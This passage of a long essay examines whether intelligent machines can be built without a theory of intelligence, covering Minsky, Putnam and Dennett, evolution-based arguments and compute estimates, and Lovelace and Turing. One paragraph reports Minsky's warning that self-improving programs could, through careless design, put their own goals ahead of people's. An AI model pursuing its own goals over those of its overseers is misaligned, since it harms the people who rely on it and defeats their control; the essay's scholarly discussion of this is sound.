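Minsky best supported the argument when he described programs that do things their programmers can't. One of his examples in 1982 was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s. Its rules take the form "if you're on the wrong side of a door, go through it". More generally, each rule gives a method to try for a certain kind of difference between the current situation and the goal. The programmer lists the kinds of thing to try but need not know which will work. Minsky wrote that a programmer can in this way program a computer to solve a problem without knowing how to solve it. He thought that within a generation researchers should be experimenting with programs that write better programs to replace themselves.

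He also described a program by Daniel Bobrow from 1965 that solved algebra problems stated in English. In one of them, Bill's father has an uncle who is twice the father's age. In two years the father will be three times Bill's age, and at present the three ages add up to 92. The program has to work out how old Bill is. It guesses that "is" means "equals" and treats the phrase "Bill's father's uncle" as a label for an unknown number, without any idea what an uncle is. This gives it three equations, where *u*, *f* and *b* are the three ages:

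*u* = 2*f*  
*f* + 2 = 3(*b* + 2)  
*u* + *f* + *b* = 92

Bill is 8, his father is 28 and the uncle is 56. Bobrow's program needed a couple of hundred facts about words. Minsky asked whether several hundred thousand such tricks might capture meaning if several hundred did not. People can add tricks without a theory of meaning, so the suggestion should appeal to anyone who wants to build first and understand later. But each trick is a small discovery about language that someone still has to make.

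In his 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step. They would use gestures and examples to convey what they wanted to huge programs that understood their intentions and wrote the code for them. Minsky came closest to the persistence argument when he wrote that "we shall no longer need to understand the inner details" of how the new programs work.

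The sentence is weaker support than it looks. Its wording comes from a version Minsky revised for the web. Minsky (1984) put it more mildly in *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, saying that we would not be "burdened with the need to understand all the smaller details" of computer code. In both versions, the program-writing programs apply knowledge about programming that people have built into them "once and for all". So Minsky was describing what people can stop understanding once intelligent programs exist, and somebody would have had to understand a good deal to build the first ones.

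Minsky's comparisons in the afterword are also about using things rather than making them. People drive cars without knowing how the engine works, and Minsky thought they run their own bodies and minds in the same way. To turn left while walking, a person tips to the left, starts to fall, and catches the fall with the next step. Nearly everyone can do this, though few could explain how. The example illustrates skill without understanding well, but walkers didn't design their own legs, so it doesn't show that people can build something they don't understand.

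Minsky followed the prediction with a warning that it is "always dangerous" to try to escape "the responsibility of understanding exactly how our wishes will be realized". The more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the more ways things can go wrong, and they may find out too late that the servant misread the goal. He mentioned *The Monkey's Paw*, the W. W. Jacobs story in which a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He also thought that people deceive themselves when they suppose they know what they want and merely can't express it, because their goals are ambiguous.

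Minsky called the last danger "the ultimate risk". People would be tempted to build programs that make themselves more and more powerful, partly because people want to avoid the effort of working out what they want. He warned that "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead such machines to place their own goals ahead of ours. His examples come from fiction, so they are no evidence that this would happen, but the reasoning about servants and means doesn't depend on them. The warning doesn't count against the persistence argument either, because the danger arises only if machines can work well without anyone understanding exactly how.

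Ten years later Minsky came closer to premise 3, when he considered replacing a worn-out brain with an artificial copy. He thought the copy could be rough, because each biological system has evolved to be insensitive to most of what goes on in the smaller systems it depends on. He also did not expect manufacturing to be an obstacle, because a million construction machines that each make a thousand parts a second could produce a trillion parts in about seventeen minutes.

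The copyists would still need to know how each of the brain's trillions of synapses relates to the two cells it joins, and how each responds to the electric fields, hormones and other chemicals around it. This is an enormous amount of knowledge about parts, but it isn't a theory of intelligence. If Minsky had stopped there, he would have accepted premise 3, at least for copying. But when he turned to making computers think in the same article, he wrote that we can put the brain's ways of working into them "when we discover how these societies work". By "societies" he meant groups of cooperating processes in the brain, so he thought we would have to discover how these processes work before we could build the machine.

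### Why he still wanted theories

In the 1982 essay, Minsky seems to contradict the persistence argument directly. He said he didn't blame people for thinking that if nobody can explain creativity, nobody can mechanize it, and added "in fact I agree with that". He left the remark out when he reprinted the essay. He may have meant only that a machine can't contain a permanently inexplicable gift, since he went on to criticize people who assume that nobody will ever explain what they can't. But a wholehearted believer in the persistence argument would have disagreed even with this narrower claim, because they would think a long enough search could produce a creative machine that nobody ever manages to explain.

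Minsky's dismissal of random trial is less convincing. He allowed it a "million billion trillion years", or 10²⁷ years, and wrote in the reprint that anything achieved so slowly is "not intelligence — just Evolution". But life on Earth has existed for only about four billion years, so evolution produced its results more than 10¹⁷ times faster than that.

Minsky made the point better in a late interview, where he said that programs that simulate Darwinian evolution can solve some problems but don't have the billions of years that evolution had to develop human brains. In 1991 he had raised the same objection to people who hoped that one huge network would learn everything by itself. He granted that one great learning search had produced the human brain, but said that it had taken a billion years and octillions of ancestors' lives. An octillion is 10²⁷, a billion times Moravec's upper limit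 of 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", which gives some idea of how rough both figures are. Minsky's objection is about speed, so it would lose its force if someone found a much faster search.

His wish for better theories of common sense had a more solid basis in the programs his colleagues and students had written. In 1961 James Slagle wrote a program that got an A on an MIT calculus exam with only about a hundred facts. Around 1970 Terry Winograd's program, which stacked toy blocks and put them in boxes, needed about a thousand. Minsky observed that it also needed more kinds of knowledge, about shapes, time, words and grammar, and more ways for one process to interrupt and check another. While one part of the program was parsing "pick up the block", another would check whether a block is something one can pick up. By this measure an expert's work is simpler than a child's play, and nobody could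 explain well what the child knows. Counting facts is a crude measure of difficulty, since the size of a fact depends on how the programmer writes it down, but the calculus program also came almost a decade before the blocks program, which supports the same conclusion.

Minsky complained that some neural-network enthusiasts of the 1960s were "actually pleased" that they didn't know how their machines worked. In *Perceptrons* (1969), he and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert worked out mathematically why some of those networks could solve certain problems and not others. Minsky recalled that many of the enthusiasts took the book as a political attack. They had some reason to, since Papert admitted in *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), an issue of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' journal *Daedalus*, that there had been "some hostility in the energy behind the research".

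The book shows how theory can help a builder, because it identified problems that a certain kind of network would never solve, however long people trained it. But Papert wrote that people had read it as proof that neural networks were finished, when he and Minsky had shown "something much less than this". The most serious limits applied to networks with a single layer, so the book did not justify giving up on all neural networks.

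### A society of mechanisms

Minsky could encourage people to build without a theory of intelligence and also demand better theories, because he thought there was no single theory of intelligence to find. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he described the mind as a large collection of "agents", each too simple to be intelligent by itself, which produce intelligence by working together. Some recognize shapes or words, some store and retrieve memories, and others supervise, detecting when one method has failed and switching to another.

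Minsky's view came partly from a failure. In the 1960s he and Papert tried to build a robot with eyes and hands. According to Minsky, one researcher tried to make it recognize objects by finding their edges and piecing them together, but some edges were hidden or faint, and others were just decoration on the surface. Another tried to pick out surfaces by their texture and shading, which also worked only some of the time. Eventually they concluded that no single method would ever be good enough, so they would have to combine several. This made the robot more robust, though never really reliable. They learned this by building the robot and watching each method fail, not from a theory of vision.

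Minsky's favourite illustration was the number three. A child can find that there are three things by counting them, matching them one to one with a standard set, or seeing them as a pair and one more. A child can also see three dots as a square with a corner missing. Minsky thought it foolish to ask which of these is the real meaning of "three". Mathematicians prefer a single chain of definitions because one wrong link makes the whole chain fail, so they notice the error quickly. People dealing with everyday problems would rather have several methods, so that when one fails they can try another.

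Minsky pointed to a neuroscience textbook on his desk as evidence that brains work like this. Its index had about 6,000 lines and referred to hundreds of specialized structures. Damage to one can leave a person unable to recall the names of animals, and damage to another can leave them unable to make long-range plans. He accused philosophers and psychologists of "physics envy" for hoping to explain all this with a few laws, as Newton did for motion. Minsky wrote that each part of the brain is what engineers call a kludge, a clumsy fix added to make something work, and that many parts probably exist to correct the faults of older ones.

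If Minsky was right, people who want to build intelligent machines are in a better position than McCarthy's call for Einsteins and Newtons suggests. They need a great many partial insights, most of them modest, but they can use each one as soon as they have it, and they can gain insights by building machines. Minsky asked how anyone could have expected to understand minds before people had experience with theories of very complicated machines. He wrote that new ideas about thinking lead to new machines, which in turn change our ideas about thinking. The part of the persistence argument he held most firmly was that people should start before they have a theory, but should expect to produce theories as they go and to need them for the next machine.

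Minsky never settled how many insights researchers would need. In 1984 he guessed that the brain contains perhaps a hundred different kinds of computer. In the 1990s he wrote of hundreds or even thousands of principles, and in the late interview he spoke of 20 or 30 strategies for learning and thinking. He counted different things each time, and except for the number of structures in the textbook, he was guessing.

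The parts also have to work together. Minsky saw in 1982 that each new kind of process interacts with the others in new ways, and so requires still more knowledge. Ten kinds of process make 45 pairs, and a thousand make almost half a million. His remedy was to keep most of the parts separate. In his theory, an agent uses a few others without any information about how they work, and the supervising agents work from summaries. But he never turned this into a general machine, and in the mid-1990s he admitted that it was still almost impossible to get any two AI programs to cooperate. In the interview, he wanted sponsors to support people for five or ten years while they developed "theories of how to combine other theories", although a good theory of that kind would be close to the central idea that he said intelligence didn't have.

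Minsky's evidence about brains is also not enough to support his advice to builders. The hundreds of structures in the textbook show that a finished brain has many mechanisms, but not that building one takes many insights, because natural selection produced them all by the same simple procedure, without any insight. To justify his advice, Minsky had to say that no procedure available to engineers could do the same in a reasonable time.

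By 1991 Minsky was willing to leave much of the work to learning. He imagined future designers as something like sculptors, who would choose which learning machines to connect, what each should learn and which should reward which, and let the machines fill in the details. He still thought people would have to design the overall arrangement.

### Putnam, Dennett and the tinker

Hilary Putnam, a philosopher at Harvard, had nearly the same picture of the mind but drew a pessimistic conclusion from it. In Daedalus, he borrowed the biologist François Jacob's comparison of evolution to a tinker who tries spare parts, such as a bicycle wheel, in new contraptions and finds that a few of them work. If evolution programmed us like that, Putnam wrote, natural intelligence could be "billions of bits of tinkering" with no "Master Program" behind them. AI would then be "one damned thing after another",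 a phrase he said the field had used about itself. Since the number of damned things might be astronomical, researchers might never get very far.

Putnam didn't think a master program was in sight either. The obvious candidate was a set of rules for induction, or drawing general conclusions from examples. He used a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show the problem with simple rules of this kind. As far as anyone knows, nobody who has ever entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. A machine that extends every pattern it finds would predict that an Inuit speaker who walks into the building will lose the language.

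Goodman answered that this prediction conflicts with a much better supported law, that people don't forget a language by entering a new place. Putnam asked how the machine was supposed to know which law had more support. It would need background knowledge, and he could see only two ways to supply it. Researchers could write it all down, which would take generations and probably produce a dull and gigantic database. Or they could build a machine that learned it from people, as a child does. He thought only the second project deserved to be called artificial intelligence. But to learn from what people say, the machine would have to understand their language, which raised many of the same difficulties.

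Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, answered Putnam in the same issue of Daedalus with a story about Minsky. In a 1978 debate at Tufts, the linguist Noam Chomsky conceded that human understanding might depend on hundreds or thousands of jerry-built gadgets, but said this would be a shame because it would make psychology uninteresting. He saw only two interesting possibilities. Psychology might be like physics, with a few deep laws, or it might have no laws at all, in which case one might as well read novels. Minsky, who was there, pointed out a third, that "psychology could turn out to be like engineering".

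Dennett thought Putnam had overlooked the same possibility, that the mind is a gadget, with good design in some places and makeshift fixes in others. Such a mind would fall between one like a crystal, which follows from a few elegant laws, and one that is chaos. Biologists find the same mix of design and fixes elsewhere in nature, for example in the chemistry of reproduction. Putnam had treated the worst case, a gadget with astronomically many unrelated parts, as the only likely alternative to a master program.

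Dennett also defended the way AI researchers test whether an idea is hopeless, which is to "Build it and see", where philosophers ask for more argument. He wrote that programs disappoint their authors all the time because they have to run, while a philosopher's thought experiment rarely surprises the philosopher. His example was CYC, Douglas Lenat's project to enter millions of common-sense facts by hand, which is very nearly the first of Putnam's two options. Dennett reported that the work was estimated to take person-centuries and that most leading figures in AI thought as little of the project as Putnam did, but he added that it had funding, "and we shall see".

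Putnam replied in his endnotes that he had never claimed to prove AI impossible. That is true, so Dennett's comparison with people who try to square the circle is unfair. Putnam also called it "nonsense" to say that the mind must be in chaos if AI fails. He wrote that the successful modifications might be partly organized in a hierarchy, and that many principles might explain how the components work together.

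That concession supports Dennett more than Putnam. If principles connect the parts, a builder who finds the principles need not rediscover each bit of tinkering separately, so the number of times evolution altered the design no longer measures how hard the job is. The number of parts is also limited. Whatever tinkering each person inherits has to fit into a genome of about six billion bits. To estimate how much people learn, Minsky cited Thomas Landauer, who reviewed memory experiments and found that nobody took in and kept more than about two bits a second for long. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, that comes to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. The experiments tested memory for things like words, pictures and music, so the figure may be far too low for skills such as skiing. Minsky admitted he could only suppose that such skills had similar limits.

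Dennett is right, against Putnam, that a mind made of many mechanisms gives no grounds for despair. Putnam suggested only that the number of mechanisms may be "astronomical". But even a small number of mechanisms can be very hard to find, and Dennett gave no reason to expect that researchers would find them soon. "Build it and see" is good advice about method, but it is no basis for predicting how many failures will come before a success, or whether there will be one.

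Putnam saw more clearly than Minsky what was missing. He ended his essay in Daedalus by allowing that the optimists might be right and that there might be a "topic-neutral" way of learning, which would work for language and everything else without a huge stock of built-in knowledge. But he thought nobody in AI had an interesting idea of how it would work. Networks that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections were a candidate already in print, and several contributors to the same issue discussed them. Putnam mentioned them as a possible model for some mental processes, and Dennett welcomed the chance to examine such machines and find out whose hunches had been correct.

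Lenat's team went on entering facts for decades without producing general common sense. Trained networks came much closer to what Putnam had asked for, since they learn languages, pictures and mathematics by much the same procedure, mostly from material people have produced. Such a network may still develop many specialized mechanisms as it learns. If so, Minsky may have been right that an intelligent machine needs many mechanisms but overestimated how much of it people would have to design.

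## Does evolution show that intelligence can be built blindly?

Natural selection produced human brains without a plan, let alone a theory of intelligence. According to the *evolution argument*, engineers should therefore be able to produce intelligence too, since they can at least plan ahead. Moravec's programme of re-evolving minds in small steps relied on this inference, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote it out roughly like this:

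(A) Evolution produced human-level intelligence.

(B) If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce it in machines before long.

(C) Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be machines with human-level intelligence before long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries, and "defeaters" to mean whatever keeps people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

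Chalmers supported (B) by pointing out that evolution has no intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should be much faster. He recognized that someone could object that evolution had supernatural help, went through a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or needed "an enormous amount of luck". He therefore suggested adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Someone who believes in miracles or extraordinary luck then has to reject (A), and (B) becomes easier to accept. This change makes the argument neater but gives no new reason to think that evolution wasn't lucky.

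Moravec used the same inference to defend his forecasts. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer pointed out that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and still were, and asked whether they would turn out like fusion power. Moravec replied, incorrectly, that fusion now seemed only ten years away. His better argument was that nobody has seen small-scale controlled fusion in nature, so it might be "astronomically difficult or impossible". But every person is direct evidence that intelligence can arise in a few kilos of matter, on a few Calories of energy, after "about a billion small evolutionary steps".

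He was right about possibility. Nature's fusion reactors are stars, which hold their fuel together by their own weight, and no engineer can copy that. A brain, by contrast, is a working example of the right size. The contrast doesn't tell us much about difficulty, though. No known animal communicates by radio, yet engineers managed it within about a decade of producing radio waves in the laboratory. As McCarthy had told Moravec, engineers can use some designs that evolution can't reach. A natural example also doesn't show how much trial and error it took. Moravec's billion steps include only the successful ones on the single line of descent that led to us.

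### Search with feedback

A machine that learns how many characters it has right can find a 20-character phrase in about five hundred tries, because it can build on partial successes, which Minsky's randomly typing monkeys can't do. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1986) used a search of this kind to explain why natural selection isn't like random typing. He programmed a computer to find METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a line from *Hamlet*. The line has 28 characters, each a letter or a space, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰.

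Dawkins wrote a second program, which starts with a random string and copies it many times with occasional errors. It picks the copy that most resembles the target phrase, however slightly, and makes the next batch of copies from that one. After 20 generations it had reached MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL, and after 43 it had the phrase. Two more runs took 64 and 41 generations. The first run took half an hour. Dawkins estimated that the same computer would need about 10³⁰ years to find the phrase by pure guessing.

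The mathematicians Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, worked out why keeping partial successes makes so much difference. Suppose that in each round a machine guesses every letter it hasn't yet got right, and keeps the correct ones. The chance that a given letter is still wrong after *r* rounds is (26/27)*ʳ*, so on average 28 × (26/27)*ʳ* letters are wrong. That number falls to one after about 88 rounds, and waiting for the last stragglers brings the average to about 104. For a phrase of *L* characters from an alphabet of *K*, the formula is

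rounds ≈ (ln *L* + 0.577) / ln(*K*/(*K* − 1)) + ½

Doubling the phrase to 56 characters adds only about 18 rounds, but it squares the number of possible strings.

Wilf and Ewens wanted to answer the objection that evolution hasn't had enough time. They pointed out that an improved gene for the eye doesn't disappear when an improved gene for the liver spreads. They applied the formula to 20,000 genes, each with a 1 in 40 chance of improving per round, and got about 390 rounds. But they had derived the 1 in 40 from the mutations that arise in a year's births, so each round is a year and the model, taken literally, implies that an entire genome could be overhauled in about four centuries. They did warn that many favourable mutations die out before they spread. The calculation shows that the objection rests on bad arithmetic, but it doesn't show how long evolution needs.

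Dawkins called his example "misleading in important ways". The program contains the target phrase and scores each copy by how closely it matches. Evolution has no target and favours whatever survives and reproduces now, so any progress towards a distant goal is a by-product.

The flaw is even worse for someone who wants to build intelligence. A person who already has the phrase doesn't need to search for it, so an engineer needs a test that can rank candidates without using the answer.

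Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, defends the weasel program as a simple model of climbing towards a single peak, but he also shows that it leaves out the need for every ancestor to be a viable animal. He illustrates this by changing HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. This is trivial if any string of letters is allowed along the way, but if every step has to be an English word, one has to find a route such as HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. For other pairs of words, the route may be very long or may not exist.

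A search can be surprisingly quick even when only one path leads to the goal. Arthur works out this case, in which the letters have to be found in a fixed order. For Dawkins's phrase, his formula gives about 730 rounds, seven times as many as before but far fewer than 10⁴⁰. Gaps in the path slow the search much more. If five of the letters are useless until all five are right, the machine has to get them all right in the same try, which takes about 14 million tries on average. With ten such letters, it takes about 200 trillion.

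As Moravec said, our ancestors show that at least one viable route to human brains exists, but not how many gaps the route had or how many tries evolution took to cross them.

### The price of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguished two versions of the evolution argument. The first is that if blind evolution produced intelligence, the problem can't be all that hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second is that engineers will be able to run an artificial version of evolution on fast computers and get the same result. The second version has the advantage that it can be quantified.

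They counted neurons because testing the candidates takes the most computation in artificial evolution, and a brain has to develop, learn and act before it can be tested. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which is a generous assumption, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. They multiplied this by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Before agriculture, humans contributed less than a millionth of this total.

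The cost of simulating one neuron depends on the level of detail. It runs from about one operation a second, if the program represents whole groups of neurons in an abstract way, to about 10¹⁰ for a model that divides each cell into many electrical compartments. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer also has to run a billion times faster than life. So the lowest and highest estimates are

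10²⁵ neurons × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ operations per second

10²⁵ neurons × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom printed 10³¹ as the lower figure, but multiplying their inputs gives 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, reached 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, and at that rate it would take about 120 years to reach the corrected low estimate and nearly 190 for the high one.

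AI companies have increased their computing faster than that, partly by spending far more money. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, at about 10²³ operations. It puts the growth in computing for the largest training runs at 3.6 times a year. On that trend, the largest run in 2026 would take about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The low estimate for evolution, a year of computing at 10³⁴ operations a second, comes to 3 × 10⁴¹ operations. If the trend continued, the largest training runs would reach that total in less than thirty years.

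The trend is unlikely to continue for that long. Good AI chips perform roughly ten trillion operations per joule. At that efficiency, 3 × 10⁴¹ operations would use all the electricity the world now generates for nearly 300 million years. Chips will improve, but they would have to improve enormously before anyone could repeat evolution neuron by neuron.

The estimate also leaves out the world in which the animals lived. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) raised this objection to a well-known 2020 AI forecast that used a similar count of neurons. Evolution took place in an environment that already existed, but a programmer has to simulate one. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) collected estimates of how much computation that might add. One proposal for simulating the whole Earth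 came to 10⁴⁵ operations, and another, which followed every molecule, came to 10⁶⁰.

Shulman and Bostrom had already considered this and thought such realism was probably unnecessary. They argued that an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning should produce it more efficiently than a copy of the Cambrian seas would. That seems right, though nobody had such an environment. Putting evolving robots into the real world would remove the need to simulate an environment, but the robots would have to evolve in real time, and important stages could take millions of years.

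An engineer could also avoid much of the work that evolution did. Computers run on mains electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy. Much of natural selection went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Selection often works against intelligence, because a bigger brain needs more food and takes longer to mature. Nobody knows how much work an engineer could save by avoiding all this. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

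That range covers almost every possible answer. Taking five orders of magnitude off 3 × 10⁴¹ leaves a job about fifteen billion times too large for the training run of 2026, while taking off 25 leaves one that a laptop doing a trillion operations a second could finish overnight. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough, and relied instead on the more general claim that the problem can't be extremely hard if evolution solved it.

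But this claim also assumes that engineers are not much worse than evolution at finding designs for minds. Engineers have foresight, as Chalmers said, but evolution had a billion years and a planet full of animals. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that support for this assumption has to come from somewhere other than evolution. And someone confident enough in engineers would not need the evolution argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that blind evolution never could.

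### Observers on lucky planets

Shulman and Bostrom also asked whether Earth is typical of planets with life. They described two kinds of universe. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life evolve intelligent inhabitants. In the other, intelligence takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

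In both universes, all observers live on planets where evolution produced intelligence, because the other planets have no observers. This is an *observation selection effect*. If we inferred from our own case that evolution usually produces intelligence, we would be making the same kind of mistake as lottery winners who have met only other winners and conclude that most tickets win. If intelligence is that rare, an engineer who wanted to evolve it reliably might have to simulate vast numbers of planets.

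Philosophers disagree about how to reason from *self-locating evidence*, which is evidence about one's own place in the world. The answer determines how much we can infer from our own existence about which universe we live in. Shulman and Bostrom explained the two main views with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing the setup but not your room number.

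Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to. You start out thinking heads and tails are equally likely. Then you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. This was certain if the coin landed heads but had a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so you should now put the probability of heads at 100/101.

The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours possibilities with more observers. Before you look at your room number, you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because it produces a hundred times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels that advantage, so you end up thinking heads and tails equally likely.

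Applied to evolution, the two assumptions come apart dramatically. With self-indication, the universe full of intelligent life gets a boost of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because it contains about that many times more observers like us. Even if all the biological evidence made rare intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, someone who reasoned this way should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. (Very easy evolution does less well, since we appeared late in the Earth's history and see no aliens.)

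A conclusion this strong, reached with almost no biology, is suspicious. The same assumption implies that anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like us exist must become certain that they do. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that some philosophers will accept this implication. For everyone else, they turned to the self-sampling assumption, under which our existence doesn't help decide between the two universes, because all the observers in both evolved. Deciding between them then requires evidence that the selection effect couldn't have produced.

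### Octopuses, crows and locks

The best evidence of that kind comes from *convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but it did not have to evolve in octopuses as well. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools.

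Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago and elephants about 100 million years ago, and both also use tools. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. If even this level of intelligence were extremely unlikely to evolve from a wormlike ancestor, it would be very odd for it to have evolved several times on one planet. This is why Moravec put so much weight on intelligent animals in 1976.

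However, these animals can't show that neurons were easy to evolve, because they all inherited them from the same ancestor. They may have inherited less obvious advantages too. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. The evidence is also missing for the last step, to human-level intelligence, which no other living species has reached. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that the first species to get there may prevent others from following, as humans may have done by wiping out their closest relatives. Crow brains may also work in a way that can't be scaled up to a human mind, just as a chess program is a poor start for a program that does anything else.

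The timing of evolution on Earth gives some evidence about these gaps, though not all of it is favourable. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that the typical time for intelligence to evolve need not be close to the lifetime of a habitable planet, and could easily be much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should expect to have appeared early, but we took over four billion years, and Earth will stay habitable for perhaps one billion more. On Carter's reasoning, the typical time is therefore probably much longer, so most planets like ours run out of time before intelligence evolves, and we were lucky.

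The same kind of reasoning limits how often we were lucky. Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec about computing power, imagined people who have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where we hear only about those who succeed. Among the successes, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a hundred will seem to take about the same time, because everyone who succeeded opened both within the hour. Each hard lock takes up a roughly equal share of the hour, and the time left over at the end is about as long.

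Now suppose that evolution had to pass through *n* hard steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the Earth's habitable lifetime. The chance of finishing by time *t* is then proportional to *tⁿ*. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and we arrived with 1.1 billion left, the share of successful planets that finish at least as early as ours is

(4.4 / 5.5)*ⁿ*

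For seven hard steps this is 21 per cent, and for fifty it is about one in 70,000. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, and at most one since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees some six million years ago. So luck can't have sped things up throughout, and most of the route from worm to human must have been ordinary evolution.

We can't tell how hard each step was from the number of hard steps, and a single step could account for the odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. That step would matter little to someone programming a computer if it was the origin of life or of the complex cell, but it would matter a great deal if it was in the design of neurons or the last stretch before human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom thought that, on the self-sampling assumption, the evidence gave perhaps moderate support to the view that intelligence wasn't extremely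 hard to evolve. That sounds about right, and it is much weaker than the certainty that the self-indication assumption provides.

None of this undermines the claim that machine intelligence is possible, because one working brain is enough to show that, however unlikely it was to evolve. But the claim that people have the resources to find another by blind search assumes that the Earth's success was not a fluke, that an artificial environment requiring few resources can replace the natural one, and that engineers can reduce the resources needed by a factor of many billions. Copying a brain requires none of these assumptions, because the odds against its evolving don't affect whether it can be copied.

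## Must a theory come before the machine?

Natural selection produced brains without anyone writing instructions, but programmers need to know what instructions to write. Some critics conclude that people must explain intelligence before they can build it. Holders of this *theory-first view* often start from what Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, the computer that Babbage planned but never finished.

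### Lovelace, Halpern and Turing

Lovelace wanted to prevent "exaggerated ideas" about the Analytical Engine's powers. In the passage collected in MacTutor's *Ada Lovelace*, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. It could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate undiscovered truths. A longer extract in Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* shows that she also expected the engine to influence science indirectly, because people who rearranged their formulas to suit it would see their subjects in a new light. Minsky hoped programming would have a similar effect.

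Mark Halpern's *No Ghost in the Machine* defends Lovelace by reading her sentence in two ways at once. A computer can do *only* what we know how to order it to do, but it can also do *all* that we know how to order. The "all" explains why computers keep doing things that look like thinking. An algorithm is a finite list of steps, each simple enough for an ordinary person, and a computer runs through billions of them too fast for anyone to follow, much as a projector turns still pictures into movement. The apparent thought is human thought that programmers have "canned". Halpern expects that people will also see a program that learns as "just more software" once investigators work out what it is doing inside.

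This argument is about who deserves the credit, and it sets no limit on what machines will do. If some algorithm could do everything a person does, Halpern would still deny that the computer was thinking, but Moravec would have the robot he wanted. Lovelace's sentence supports the theory-first view only if people can't order a machine to do what they can't explain, and Halpern's own example of the cat program counts against that.

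Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered Lovelace in several ways. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing the machines she knew about, and that her evidence gave her no reason to expect more. He also argued that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any other digital computer. If any digital computer can think for itself, the Analytical Engine could have been programmed to do so. Halpern accuses Turing of a "shabby" suggestion that Lovelace left room for originality by omitting the word "only". Turing's reply doesn't suggest this, and Halpern himself points out that Turing later included the "only" when paraphrasing her.

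Turing also considered the complaint that a machine can never surprise us. He wrote that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he did his calculations in a hurry. Halpern thinks surprise proves nothing, and gives the example of a magician who promises to make an elephant vanish. The audience is surprised whether the elephant disappears or is still standing there when the curtain opens. Turing did not expect his answer to silence anyone, but he also identified a mistake behind the complaint, the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. People can write a rule without knowing what it will do. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the next answer.

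Turing's best reply was to propose a machine that learns. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people would need fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, like a child's mind, and educating it. An experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep the better ones. This resembles evolution, except that an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can choose a change that might fix it. Turing expected that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He had tried teaching a child machine by reward and punishment, but admitted his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

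Earlier in the paper, Turing allowed for a machine that works "but whose manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors". He was deciding what should count as a machine, and he didn't want his definition to exclude one that engineers had developed largely by experiment. People sometimes read the remark as a prediction, but it shows only that he found such a machine conceivable. He conceded that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" that anyone would build one.

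### Engines, crops and aeroplanes

Engineers have built other things before anyone could explain them fully, though what they lacked differed from case to case.

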